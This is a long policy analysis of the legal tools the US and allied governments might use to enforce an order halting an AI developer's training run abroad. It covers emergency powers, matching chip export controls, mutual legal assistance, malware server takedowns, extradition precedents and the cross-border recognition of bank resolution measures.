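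France would probably rely on its own emergency powers, since national security remains a matter for EU member states. During riots in the Pacific territory of New Caledonia in May 2024, the French government declared a state of emergency and, at almost the same time, had the local telecoms operator block TikTok. It based the block on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that French judges developed during the First World War to let officials exceed their normal powers in a crisis.

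The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, declined to suspend the block while it was in force, and the government lifted it after two weeks. In April 2025 the court ruled that the block had been unlawful because it was total and had no end date. The court accepted that the government may shut off a service in exceptional circumstances, but only for a limited time and only if no milder measure will do. A French prime minister could therefore issue a matching halt order the same day, and the court might not rule on it for months, but an order with no end date would then be vulnerable to being struck down.

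### Weaker powers in Japan, South Korea and Canada

Japan's AI law of 2025 promotes the technology and has no penalties. It lets the government investigate, advise and ask for cooperation. Another 2025 law lets the police and the armed forces break into and disable servers that attackers are using, normally with the approval of an independent commission. This power might help against a model that was already attacking Japanese infrastructure, but not against a training run. The government would probably need new legislation to compel a law-abiding data centre in Japan to stop.

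South Korea's comprehensive AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, places safety duties on developers of very large models and lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation. The minister therefore cannot use this power to halt development that is dangerous but lawful. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

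Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have let a minister order a company to stop using a high-impact system that created a serious risk of imminent harm, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. That leaves the Emergencies Act, which the government invoked on 14 February 2022 against truckers' blockades. Banks began freezing accounts within days, and the government ended the emergency after nine days. A federal judge ruled in January 2024 that declaring the emergency had not been justified, and an appeal court agreed two years later.

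In both the Canadian and French cases, a government with a broad emergency law could act almost at once, and courts ruled on the measure's legality after it had ended. A short halt could stay in force under such a law, but a halt of a year or more would need a firmer legal basis, most likely a new statute.

### Matching controls on chip-making equipment

Coordinated export licensing is the closest precedent for allies issuing matching orders on AI. On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. American companies dominate some parts of the equipment market, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms are major suppliers of equipment for several other steps. If neither country had adopted similar restrictions, Chinese chipmakers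 could have bought much of what they needed from Dutch and Japanese firms.

| Country | Controls in force | Days after the US announcement | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | October 2022 | 0–14 | Advanced chips, chip-making equipment, supercomputer uses, and help from American citizens and residents |
| Japan | 23 July 2023 | 289 | 23 types of equipment, for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and other steps |
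| Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | 329 | Certain advanced lithography and deposition equipment |

Both governments acted under export laws they already had, but neither acted quickly. Diplomacy took about five months before either government committed itself in public. The Dutch told their parliament on 8 March 2023 that new controls were coming, and Japan published its plan on 31 March. Japan then took nearly four months to put its rules into force, and the Netherlands took nearly six. A halt order would not necessarily take as long, since the chip controls required detailed technical lists and nobody thought a disaster was weeks away.

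Japan and the Netherlands also adopted narrower rules than the United States. Neither country copied the American restriction on citizens helping Chinese chip factories. Neither named China as the target, although Japan made licences easier to get for exports to 42 friendly destinations, which did not include China. The Netherlands left out some older lithography machines that the United States later restricted, and took over their licensing only in September 2024.

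Meanwhile, Chinese customers bought heavily. China accounted for 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and 29% in 2023, reaching 46% in the third quarter of 2023, just as the Dutch rules took effect. Not all of this was leakage. ASML said that much of it came from older orders, and many of the machines were of types that no government had restricted. Still, almost a year's notice gives buyers time to stockpile, and the same notice could give an AI developer time to finish a training run.

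A licence requirement also does less than a halt order, because it stops future shipments but leaves the machines already in China running. Matching export controls might likewise keep new chips from reaching the hypothetical company's foreign data centres, but they would not stop it from using the chips already there.

### Nexperia

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government acted much more directly against a company on its territory. Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. The economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law for keeping essential goods available in an emergency that no government had used before. He cited serious failings in how the company was run and a risk that knowledge and production capacity would leave Europe.

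The order barred Nexperia for a year from moving assets, technology or staff, or changing its management, without the minister's consent. Ordinary production could continue. On 1 October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, a specialised company court in Amsterdam suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. A week later it gave an independent administrator control of nearly all the shares. Within about eight days, the Dutch state and a Dutch court had taken control from the owner.

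The United States had put Wingtech on its export blacklist in 2024 and extended the blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries the day before the Dutch order. Court records show that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to gain an exemption. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. The case shows a European minister finding an old statute and using it quickly while there was American pressure in the same direction. It was not a matching order, however, because the Dutch and American measures did different things.

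On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which package about 70% of its chips. Carmakers in Europe, Japan and North America warned of shortages, and Honda cut production. The Chinese subsidiary told its staff that they could ignore instructions from the Netherlands and began to operate on its own. China relaxed its ban in November, after a broader truce with the United States, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after making it. The court case continued, and in February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation of the company and kept Zhang suspended.

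The statute would be of little use against an AI developer, because it is designed to keep goods available, while a halt order is meant to stop development. The subsidiary's defiance is more relevant. The Dutch government controlled the headquarters, the board and the shares, but the Chinese factories still broke away because another government supported them. If the American company's French or Japanese subsidiary defied headquarters with its host government's support, the United States would be in a similar position. The case also suggests that a court order obtained by insiders can last longer than a minister's order, because foreign governments find it harder to bargain over.

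### What a joint declaration would add

The United States and its allies could jointly declare that an AI system has created an emergency. This would show companies and the public that the allies agree, and it could help to satisfy statutes that require an emergency. But a declaration doesn't authorise anyone to enter a data centre. Each government still needs a power under its own law, and each court will apply that law's test.

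In the coronavirus pandemic, allies acted at different speeds and with different legal powers. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but its recommendations to governments were not binding. The United States declared a public health emergency the next day under an existing statute. Britain made its first coronavirus regulations on 10 February, also under an existing act, but did not lock down until late March. Japan had to amend its law in March before it could declare an emergency on 7 April, and even then officials could only ask most businesses to close.

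Governments could shorten these gaps by preparing before a crisis. British officials could draft emergency regulations for a named type of data centre and leave the date blank. French officials could prepare a decree with a fixed end date, given the TikTok ruling. Japan would need to pass a law first. If the other three governments acted on the first day and Japan could not, the hypothetical company would keep the fifth of its computing power located in Japan, plus any it could move there. To stop the Japanese machines, the allies would have to rely on the company's consent or look for a crime that Japanese police could investigate.

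## Mutual legal assistance and police cooperation

Police can search a data centre and seize its servers, and many treaties let one country's prosecutors ask another country's police to do so. The United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1994 and later merged it with an agreement between the United States and the European Union. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Instrument as contemplated by Article 3(2)* (2009) contains the combined text, which took effect in 2010. The treaty would do little to help enforce an American halt order, because it covers only criminal cases and is mostly used to obtain evidence.

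### From San Francisco to Wales

Suppose a federal prosecutor in San Francisco is investigating the developer for a crime and wants the servers in its Welsh data centre. She writes a request that summarises the facts and describes the building to search and the items to seize. The request goes to the Office of International Affairs at the US Department of Justice, the American central authority, and then to the Home Office in London. She can't send it directly to the Welsh police. In an urgent case the Americans can ask by telephone and confirm in writing within ten days.

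Home Office officials check for any reason to refuse the request, and they may ask for more information. If they accept it, they pass it to British police or prosecutors, who apply to a judge for a warrant under British law. After the search, every official who has had custody of a seized item certifies its condition, so that an American court will accept the item as evidence. The Home Office then sends the items to California. Britain normally pays for this process, and the Americans must return the items when they have finished with them, unless Britain waives this requirement.

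Even a successful request for mutual legal assistance might not stop a training run. Police who search a working business often copy the data they need and leave the computers in place. A copy of the weights and training logs would probably satisfy a prosecutor who wants evidence, and the company could continue the run.

### What the Home Office could refuse

The Home Office may refuse an American request that would impair Britain's "sovereignty, security, or other essential interests" or conflict with important public policy. It may also refuse if it regards the offence as political or purely military, or if a court has already tried the suspect for it. Before refusing, it must discuss with the Americans whether Britain could help on certain conditions. The phrase "essential interests" is broad, and a British government could plausibly rely on it if it thought the model was safe or valuable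 to the economy.

Britain may also refuse a request for a search if its own police could not search and seize in similar circumstances. This is close to requiring dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Training a powerful model is not a crime in Britain, so Britain could refuse a search on this ground.

A regulator can use the treaty only when it is investigating conduct with a view to prosecuting it or referring it to prosecutors. An order under the AI Kill Switch bill would not qualify, because the bill's penalties are civil. The UK government's *Mutual legal assistance* treats civil requests separately from criminal ones, and civil requests are mainly for delivering documents and taking evidence.

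Delivering the order would not help much either. If US authorities had a court order in a criminal case, they could ask British officials to hand it to the subsidiary's directors, but under the treaty, this would not create a duty in British law to obey it.

### If defying the order were a crime

Congress could make it a crime to defy a halt order. (Even under the current bill, a company that wilfully disobeyed a federal court's injunction might be guilty of criminal contempt.) American prosecutors could then use the treaty provision that comes closest to stopping an activity, under which each country promises to help the other freeze, seize and forfeit the "proceeds and instrumentalities of crime". A server used for a forbidden training run is arguably an instrumentality, so prosecutors could ask for the machine itself to be seized rather than for a copy of its contents.

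Britain could still refuse the search if the training was lawful there. Making defiance a crime could also slow the Americans down. Where help is available under the treaty, neither government may enforce a measure that requires someone in the other's territory to act until the two have consulted. If the talks fail, either can end the restriction by giving 21 days' written notice, but no sooner than 60 days after the request for talks. The two governments could also agree to skip the wait. The British government might invoke this clause if an American court threatened engineers in Wales with penalties for leaving the machines on. The Americans would reply that the clause doesn't apply because the treaty offers no help with shutting down a data centre.

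Breakaway engineers would be easier to act against. If they lock headquarters out of the machines or copy the weights without permission, they may well be committing a computer misuse offence under British law. British police could open their own case, arrest the engineers and seize the machines without waiting for a formal American request. The treaty leaves room for this kind of direct cooperation between police forces. It also allows joint investigative teams, in which a British member can ask British authorities for a search without a request from the Americans.

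### How long requests take

The best-known figure for how long requests take is about ten months, from a 2013 report by a group that President Obama appointed to review American surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks. The figure is old and covers requests to the United States, many of them from foreign police seeking emails held by American companies. An American request to Britain could be faster or slower. An average is also a poor guide to an urgent case in which ministers on both sides want a result.

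Recent official figures are scarce. The US Department of Justice's *Performance Budget FY 2027 Congressional Submission* says that its international office "cannot keep up" with demand and that the growing workload could lengthen response times for domestic and foreign partners. In Britain, a minister told MPs that the Home Office will neither confirm nor deny that it has made or received a request (Parallel Parliament, *Criminal Investigation*, 2026), so outsiders can't time individual cases.

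Within the European Union, requests for electronic evidence averaged 120 days before new rules took effect in August 2026, according to the privacy association IAPP. That figure may be a legal limit rather than a measured average, because the older European Investigation Order gives authorities 30 days to accept a request and 90 more to carry it out.

A training run with six months left would finish before a request that took ten months. Even if the request took only 120 days, the run would complete two-thirds of its remaining work in that time.

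### Faster ways to get data

Governments have spent the past decade trying to speed up mutual legal assistance requests, mostly by letting investigators seek data directly from the company that holds it.

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 confirmed that American courts can make a provider under their jurisdiction hand over data it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. So the prosecutor in San Francisco may not need British help to get records from the Californian parent. The act also allows agreements under which each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's providers. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and one with Australia in January 2024. In the first two years of the British agreement, Britain sent American providers more than 20,000 orders, nearly all for intercepting communications, while the United States sent British providers 63. American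 authorities may not use the agreement to target anyone in Britain, including the engineers in Wales.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has the shortest deadlines. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one member state have been able to order an online service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*. They can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, and may be able to extend this by 30. Denmark does not take part. The law firm Bird & Bird notes that the regulation covers only data already stored when the order is made. A preservation order would stop a provider from deleting files, but a customer could go on using them.

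The EU e-Evidence Regulation could be useful if the developer rents its machines. A French prosecutor with a criminal case might order a cloud company in Ireland to hand over a customer's files, perhaps including the model's weights, the same day. But the United States cannot issue such orders, and not every European authority is ready to. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) found that the Netherlands and many other member states had significant gaps in implementation on the day the rules began to apply.

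A second protocol to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, would extend some of this beyond Europe. It would let investigators ask foreign providers directly for a subscriber's identity, and obtain stored data through a faster channel when someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. The protocol opened for signature in May 2022 and needed five ratifications to take effect, but only Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023. A model that was about to cause deaths might qualify as an emergency, and investigators could then quickly learn who was running it and where.

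Securities regulators have an arrangement that doesn't depend on prosecutors. Under a 2002 memorandum of their international association, IOSCO, a regulator can ask a foreign counterpart for bank records, trading records and testimony. The counterpart is not supposed to refuse just because the conduct would be lawful in its own country. An enhanced version from 2016 adds help with freezing assets, where local law allows. Neither version is legally binding.

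The IOSCO memorandum is probably the best model for AI regulators, because it allows cooperation before anyone has decided whether there was a crime. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart could exchange test results on similar terms. Before letting a regulator sign, IOSCO also checks that it has the legal power to obtain and share information, and some countries changed their laws to join. An AI version could require each member to have the legal power to stop a training run.

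### Server seizures on a single day

Police have shut down computers in several countries on the same day, which is the strongest evidence that criminal cooperation can be fast enough for a halt order. On 26 January 2021, police took control of the servers that ran Emotet, a network of hijacked computers whose operators sold other criminals access to them. There were several hundred servers around the world, and authorities in eight countries took part, according to *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) by Eurojust and Europol, the EU agencies through which prosecutors and police coordinate.

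Police used ordinary mutual legal assistance for part of the takedown of the Emotet malware network. German officers seized 17 servers in Germany, and police in the Netherlands, Lithuania and Ukraine seized others at Germany's request (BornCity, *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure*, 2021). Foreign police working with the FBI also replaced the malware on servers in their own jurisdictions with a harmless file, which infected computers then downloaded as if it were an update (US Department of Justice, *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*).

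Preparing the Emotet takedown took much longer. German investigators had opened their case in August 2018, 29 months before the takedown. Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners spent nearly two years mapping the network, according to WiredGov's *NCA in international takedown of notorious malware Emotet* (2021).

The result did not last either. In April 2021 the police mass-uninstalled Emotet from infected computers, but The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reported that it was running again almost ten months after the takedown. Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, found new infected emails on 15 November.

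Operation Endgame made this kind of action a regular campaign. In its first round, in May 2024, authorities acted simultaneously in seven countries and arrested four people, according to Eurojust's *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024). heise online's *Operation Endgame* reported that they took more than 100 servers and 1,300 internet domains out of service. Prosecutors had been exchanging information through Eurojust since 2022, so this round also followed about two years of work.

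Later rounds of Operation Endgame were larger, but some of the targets came back. During one week in June 2026, authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains (Eurojust, *Operation Endgame continues*, 2026). One target was StealC, a program that steals passwords. Five months later, investigators dismantled another 102 StealC servers (Otto, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*, 2026). Either the June action had missed them or the operators had set up new ones. DanaBot, another target, had resurfaced by November 2025 (TechRadar, *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*).

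An AI developer's data centres would be much easier to find than Emotet's servers, which its operators hid among legitimate ones. A site large enough to train a frontier model has a street address and uses an enormous amount of electricity. Police would not need most of the two years they spent mapping Emotet. The developer would also struggle more to rebuild. A criminal can rent a few hundred ordinary servers within days, but nobody can quickly replace tens of thousands of specialised chips. So a seizure would probably stop a training run for longer than it stopped Emotet. A finished model is more like malware, because the developer could start again from one surviving copy.

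These operations are less encouraging as a legal precedent, because every country that took part already treated the conduct as a crime and no government wanted to protect the people responsible. Emotet's operators were unlikely to contest a seizure in court, but a developer with a lawful business in Wales would send lawyers within hours, and its British employees and customers would complain to their members of parliament.

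### The French case against X

The closest precedent for a lawful company in a friendly country is the French criminal investigation of the American company X. Prosecutors suspect it of complicity in distributing child pornography and of creating sexual deepfakes, among other offences. They searched its French office in February 2026 and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, to appear on 20 April (CP24, 2026; Fortune, 2026).

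In April the US Department of Justice reportedly refused to help. In a letter seen by the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted by WDEZ, the department accused France of "wrongfully regulating through prosecution the business activities of a social media platform". The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no knowledge of the letter.

French authorities could search an office in France without American help, but they needed that help to reach evidence and witnesses in the United States, and the American government apparently sided with the company. Lawfare noted that Musk had the backing of a government that shared his outlook. The dispute also concerned free speech, on which France and the United States have long disagreed, so allies might be more willing to cooperate against an AI model they both considered dangerous.

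But a host government that wanted to protect an AI developer could make almost the same objection to an American halt order, that the United States was using criminal law to regulate a business that had broken no local law. The treaty's exception for "essential interests" would probably cover a refusal. If American prosecutors could not get the machines, they might then request the extradition of the people who run them.

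## Extraditing developers who defy a halt order

Before the United States can ask Britain to extradite an engineer from the Welsh data centre, American prosecutors must charge the engineer with a crime. The AI Kill Switch bill in the U.S. Congress has only civil penalties, so prosecutors would have to bring the charge under some other law. The same conduct would normally have to be a crime under British law too.

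### From the request to the plane

The American request goes to Britain's Home Secretary, who certifies it and passes it to a district judge in London. The judge issues a warrant and the police arrest the engineer. In an urgent case the police can make a provisional arrest first, and the extradition treaty gives the United States 60 days to send the full request. A provisional arrest might take a day or two, but the later steps are slower, and the judge may release the engineer on bail while they proceed.

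At the hearing, the judge checks that the conduct is a crime in both countries (dual criminality) and is punishable in each by at least a year in prison. The United States has to show grounds for arresting the engineer, but not that the engineer is probably guilty.

The engineer can then raise several objections. Extradition treaties traditionally exclude political offences such as treason. The British statute is narrower and mainly protects people whom a foreign state is pursuing because of their opinions, race or religion. Neither rule would help an engineer who kept a model running for money, and probably neither would help one who did it to protest American policy. The judge must also refuse extradition if it would violate the engineer's human rights, for instance because of prison conditions or a disproportionate effect on family life.

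The forum bar may be the most useful objection for people in Wales. It lets a judge refuse extradition when much of the conduct happened in Britain and extraditing the person would not be in the interests of justice. In 2018 the High Court relied partly on this rule when it refused to extradite Lauri Love, whom American prosecutors accused of hacking government computers from his home in England. The judges were also worried about his health in an American prison.

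If the judge allows the extradition, the Home Secretary has two months to order it and can refuse only on a few grounds, such as a risk of the death penalty. The engineer can ask the High Court for permission to appeal. Ministers in Canada and New Zealand have more discretion, so the outcome there depends more on politics.

Extradition can also depend on the developer's nationality. Britain extradites its own citizens to the United States, France doesn't, and Japan's treaty with the United States lets the Japanese government choose. A French engineer at the hypothetical company's French site would therefore be safe from extradition while she stayed in France, but an American colleague there would not.

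### Finding a crime that both countries punish

Export control law gives American prosecutors their most serious charge. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison, which easily satisfies the American side of the minimum sentence test. If the government wrote its halt order as an export restriction, an executive who then sent updated weights from California to Wales could face that charge.

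Britain has export offences and has extradited people in export cases. One was Saeid Haji Agha Mousaei, whom American prosecutors accused of helping to route electronic testing equipment to Iran through third countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Iranian National Extradited to United States for Alleged Scheme*. A British judge would ask whether the conduct would be a crime if it took place in Britain. That is harder to answer if Britain does not require an export licence for the weights.

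Engineers who keep training on weights that are already in Wales are in a stronger position to resist extradition than the executive, because British export law mostly punishes sending things abroad, which they have not done. Because they acted outside the United States, the judge may also have to ask whether Britain would punish the same conduct if someone committed it outside Britain. The same difficulty arises if the United States sanctions the developer and Britain does not.

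Criminal contempt is a weaker basis for extradition than it looks. An American court could order the company to stop and prosecute its managers for disobeying, but English law usually treats disobeying an injunction as civil contempt. Although civil contempt can lead to prison, the UK Supreme Court held in *R v O'Brien* (2014) that it is not a criminal offence for the purposes of extradition law.

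Even if Britain issued a matching order, defying it might not be an extraditable offence, because extradition requires a crime punishable by at least a year in prison and emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can punish disobedience with no more than three months. British police could still arrest the engineers under those regulations, so the Americans would have less need for extradition.

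Fraud is the charge most likely to support extradition, because nearly every country punishes it. An executive who falsely gave the confirmation of compliance that the Kill Switch bill requires, to keep earning revenue, would probably have committed a crime in both countries. An executive who publicly announced that the model would keep running would have deceived nobody, so the United States may find it easier to extradite people who conceal their defiance than people who are open about it.

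### Four executives who fought extradition

Ian Norris ran the British engineering company Morgan Crucible. American prosecutors charged him with fixing the price of carbon products and then obstructing the investigation. In *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008), the House of Lords refused to extradite him for price-fixing. The alleged cartel had ended in 2000, and Britain's criminal offence of price-fixing came into force only in 2003. The Americans argued that a secret cartel had always been a conspiracy to defraud, but the judges held that secrecy alone was not enough.

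Norris could still be extradited on the obstruction charges, because interfering with witnesses and destroying documents were crimes in both countries. He lost a final human rights appeal in February 2010, and Britain extradited him in March. An American jury convicted him of conspiring to obstruct justice, and he received 18 months in prison. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2011.

*Norris* is a bad precedent for a government trying to enforce a halt order abroad. Defying such an order would be a new kind of offence, and if an ally made it a crime a week later, the law would not cover what the engineers had already done. But the case suggests that prosecutors can sometimes have people extradited for a cover-up even when they can't for the original conduct.

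Meng Wanzhou's extradition case involved an American law that Canada did not share. Canadian police arrested her, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport on 1 December 2018. American prosecutors said she had misled the bank HSBC about Huawei's links to a company doing business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking American sanctions. By then, Canada had lifted most of its own sanctions on Iran. Her lawyers argued that the bank would have faced no such risk in Canada, so the same lie would not have been fraud there.

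In May 2020 Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes rejected this argument. She found that the essence of the alleged conduct was deceiving a bank, and that she could consider American sanctions as background that explained why the deception was dangerous. A British judge who followed her could treat a halt order the same way. If the developer told its bank that it was obeying the order while it kept training, the order would help explain the bank's risk, even though it had no legal force in Britain.

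No judge decided whether Canada should surrender Meng. In September 2021 she made a deal with American prosecutors, who withdrew the request, and she flew home. China released two Canadians it had detained shortly after her arrest. An American judge dismissed the charges against Meng in December 2022.

American prosecutors accused Mike Lynch, founder of the British software company Autonomy, of inflating its results before Hewlett-Packard bought it for about $11 billion in 2011. His main argument against extradition was that a case about a British company and its British chief executive belonged in Britain. A British district judge rejected this in July 2021, the Home Secretary ordered his extradition in January 2022, and the High Court refused him permission to appeal in April 2023. Britain sent him to San Francisco the next month, and a jury there acquitted him in June 2024. In a separate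 civil case, a London judge put Hewlett-Packard's losses at more than £700 million in July 2025.

Lynch had sold his company to an American buyer, which made a trial in California easier to justify. The Welsh engineers might have a stronger case under the forum bar if their model had harmed nobody in the United States, but any harm there would weaken it.

Kim Dotcom, the founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, is still in New Zealand almost 15 years after his arrest. According to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026), the United States requested his extradition in 2012 on charges that included copyright infringement, racketeering and fraud. New Zealand's Supreme Court did not decide until 2020 that he was eligible for surrender on 12 of the 13 charges. The justice minister ordered the surrender in August 2024, and Dotcom challenged that decision too.

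Much of the later argument concerned the sentence Dotcom could face. An American lawyer advised the minister that he could receive between 30 and 150 years, while the minister thought 12 to 15 years was likely for equivalent crimes in New Zealand. The minister decided that this difference would not "shock the conscience" of properly informed New Zealanders, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Dotcom's case on 1 July 2026. Dotcom is on bail and has one appeal left (Pal, *Kim Dotcom loses latest appeal against extradition to US from New Zealand*, 2026). He has asked the Supreme Court for permission to bring it (Courts of New Zealand, *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police*, 2026).

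Delay can defeat an extradition request. In June 2026 New Zealand's Supreme Court declined to send a man to Australia over an alleged assault in 2014, according to TheLawyerMag's *Supreme Court finds man ineligible for surrender under Extradition Act* (2026). Dotcom had also complained of undue delay, but the High Court of New Zealand (2025) rejected his whole case.

Two of Dotcom's colleagues avoided extradition by offering to plead guilty in New Zealand. The United States dropped its extradition requests, and a judge sent each of them to prison for about two and a half years. The two men also let the United States have computers that litigation and encryption had kept from American investigators for a decade. Local prosecution might work for some AI engineers too, but only if what they did is a crime in the host state.

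| Executive | Host state | Time from arrest to outcome | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ian Norris | Britain | About 5 years | Surrender on the obstruction charges only |
| Meng Wanzhou | Canada | 2 years 10 months | American withdrawal of the request |
| Mike Lynch | Britain | 3 years 3 months | Surrender, then acquittal |
| Kim Dotcom | New Zealand | Almost 15 years so far | Bail, with an application to the Supreme Court |

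A training run with six months left would have finished in all four cases. Extradition also did little to stop Megaupload. US authorities took the site offline in January 2012 by seizing its domain names and its servers in Virginia. A year later, while on bail, Dotcom launched a new file-storage service from New Zealand.

### Slow cases and ordinary ones

These four cases make extradition look slower than it usually is. People who consent, or who can't pay for years of appeals, may leave within weeks or months, but few of their cases become famous. One that did was that of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He dropped his opposition and flew to New York nine days after police in the Bahamas arrested him in December 2022.

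Recent export-control and hacking cases mostly fall in between. Prosecutors charged a man named Kirakosyan in July 2024 over exports to Russia, and Germany surrendered him 13 months later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department also obtained a suspect from Estonia in a case about semiconductors for the Russian military. In 2025, Italy arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese national whom the United States accuses of hacking for the Chinese state, and it had extradited him by late April 2026, according to FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026).

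Senior executives at an AI developer could afford the same kind of lawyers as Lynch, and the company might pay the bills, so their extraditions would probably take about as long as those in the famous cases. A junior engineer without the company's support might be extradited much sooner.

The European arrest warrant is far quicker. EU countries have used it among themselves since 2004. A judge decides without a minister's approval, normally within ten days if the person consents and within 60 days of the arrest if not, with a possible extension of 30 days. In recent years, the average has been about three weeks with consent and two months without it, according to the European Commission. An EU country can't refuse to surrender someone merely because they are its citizen.

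The judge also skips the dual criminality test for 32 categories of serious crime, including fraud and computer-related crime, if the requesting country punishes the offence with at least three years in prison. Defying a halt order is not one of the categories, although a prosecutor might try to describe it as computer-related crime. For offences outside the list, the test can still block extradition. In 2018 a German court refused to send the Catalan leader Carles Puigdemont to Spain for rebellion because his conduct would not have been a comparable crime in Germany.

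American prosecutors cannot use this system. France could use it to help enforce its own matching order if French law made defiance a serious crime and the engineers fled to Belgium. Britain has had a similar arrangement with the EU since Brexit, but countries can refuse to surrender their own citizens under it, and several do.

### Arrests over AI chips

American prosecutors do not appear to have extradited anyone over AI chips in 2025 or 2026. They have mostly arrested people who were already in the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice said two men had been arrested in a case over servers that allegedly went to China, while a third, a Taiwanese citizen named Chang, remained a fugitive. In another case, the department announced that agents had arrested Benlin Yuan, a Canadian who lives in Ontario, while he was in Virginia, where he ran a company. They would have needed Canada's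 help to arrest him at home.

Other governments have brought their own cases. Singapore charged two men with defrauding the server makers Dell and Supermicro by lying about who would receive the equipment, according to Singapore Law Watch. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the "central figure", over 130 servers with advanced Nvidia chips (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). Breaking American export controls is not a crime in Taiwan, so the prosecutors used charges such as breach of trust (Mills, *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan*, 2026). The suspects had allegedly forged documents and staged a fake audit of a data centre. Officials stopped 56 of the servers at the border, but the other 74 went to China.

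A friendly government can therefore find a local crime to charge when suspects have lied, and it can act on the goods as well as the people. Taiwan has no extradition treaty with the United States, so local prosecution may have been the only option there.

### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Extradition may still be worth using because it can change people's behaviour long before a court decides anything. An American charge doesn't expire, and it exposes the accused to arrest when they travel abroad. Meng was arrested while changing planes in Vancouver. A grand jury indicted Reza Dindar, an Iranian, in 2014 over exports of military sonar equipment, and Panama extradited him in April 2026, as Arab News' *Iranian extradited to US to face 2014 smuggling indictment* (2026) reported.

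AI engineers have a lot to lose from such a charge. Many of the best jobs in the field are with American companies. If a lawyer told engineers on the first day that restarting the machines might mean 20 years in prison, some would go home. Deterring them is probably the most useful thing extradition law could do for a halt order, and it requires very little from the issuing state.

It would have to persuade nearly everyone, though, because a few people can keep a training run going. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, but only three interruptions required significant intervention by staff. If most of the Welsh team resigned and a handful stayed, the run might well finish, and the completed model would need even less attention.

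The threat of extradition is also weakest against the people most likely to keep working. A French engineer who never leaves France can ignore it, as can anyone whose host government has promised protection. Others may think the model is worth the risk. If the threat doesn't deter them, an extradition request will not shut down the machines, and even a quick provisional arrest removes only the people the police can find and a judge is willing to hold.

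## Recognition of bank resolution measures

Banking is one of the few fields in which governments have agreed in advance to consider giving legal force to a foreign regulator's emergency order. They built the system after the 2008 financial crisis because a large bank can fail within days and usually operates in dozens of countries. This system is a closer model for enforcing an ally's order to halt AI development than anything in criminal law.

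### A weekend takeover and foreign contracts

In a resolution, a public authority takes over and restructures a failing bank. Officials prefer to do this between Friday evening and Monday morning, while markets are closed. They may sell the bank, move its healthy parts to a new company, or carry out a bail-in, which cancels some of the bank's debts or turns them into shares so that investors bear the losses.

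These steps change other people's contracts, which are often governed by foreign law. Suppose the Swiss regulator cancels a Swiss bank's bond that is governed by English law. An investor could sue in London for full payment, and an English judge would normally hold that only English law can cancel the debt. Derivatives, which are contracts tied to things like interest rates, cause a different problem because they often let one side end the contract if the other gets into trouble. If thousands of trading partners do this at once, as they did to Lehman Brothers in 2008, the rescue can fail at the start.

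In 2011 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a forum of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published an international standard, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions*. It calls on each country either to recognise a foreign resolution or to support it with measures under its own law. The FSB added detail in *Principles for Cross-border Effectiveness of Resolution Actions* (2015), which favours comprehensive statutes. It treats contract clauses as critical until countries have passed such statutes and as a useful supplement afterwards.

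The 2014 consultation draft of those principles advised countries not to insist on reciprocity, because a country that did might have to refuse a measure in its own interest. It would have let them refuse only if the foreign measure threatened local financial stability, conflicted with public policy or had material fiscal implications. Eitel, Gladin and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *Cross-Border Recognition of Resolution Actions* that these exceptions still leave regulators some room to refuse measures that don't suit them. The standard is also not binding.

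### Recognition by statute

Britain's recognition power dates from January 2015, more than six years after Lehman failed. Under the *Banking Act 2009*, the Bank of England must decide whether to recognise a foreign resolution once it has been notified of one. It can accept all of the action, part of it or none, and the Treasury has to approve the decision. The Bank asks whether the action is broadly comparable to a British resolution in its aims and likely results. If it is, Cull (2026), in *Being ready for cross-border resolution*, explains that the Bank can refuse only if:

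- recognition would harm financial stability in Britain;
- Britain needs to use its own powers over the bank's British branch;
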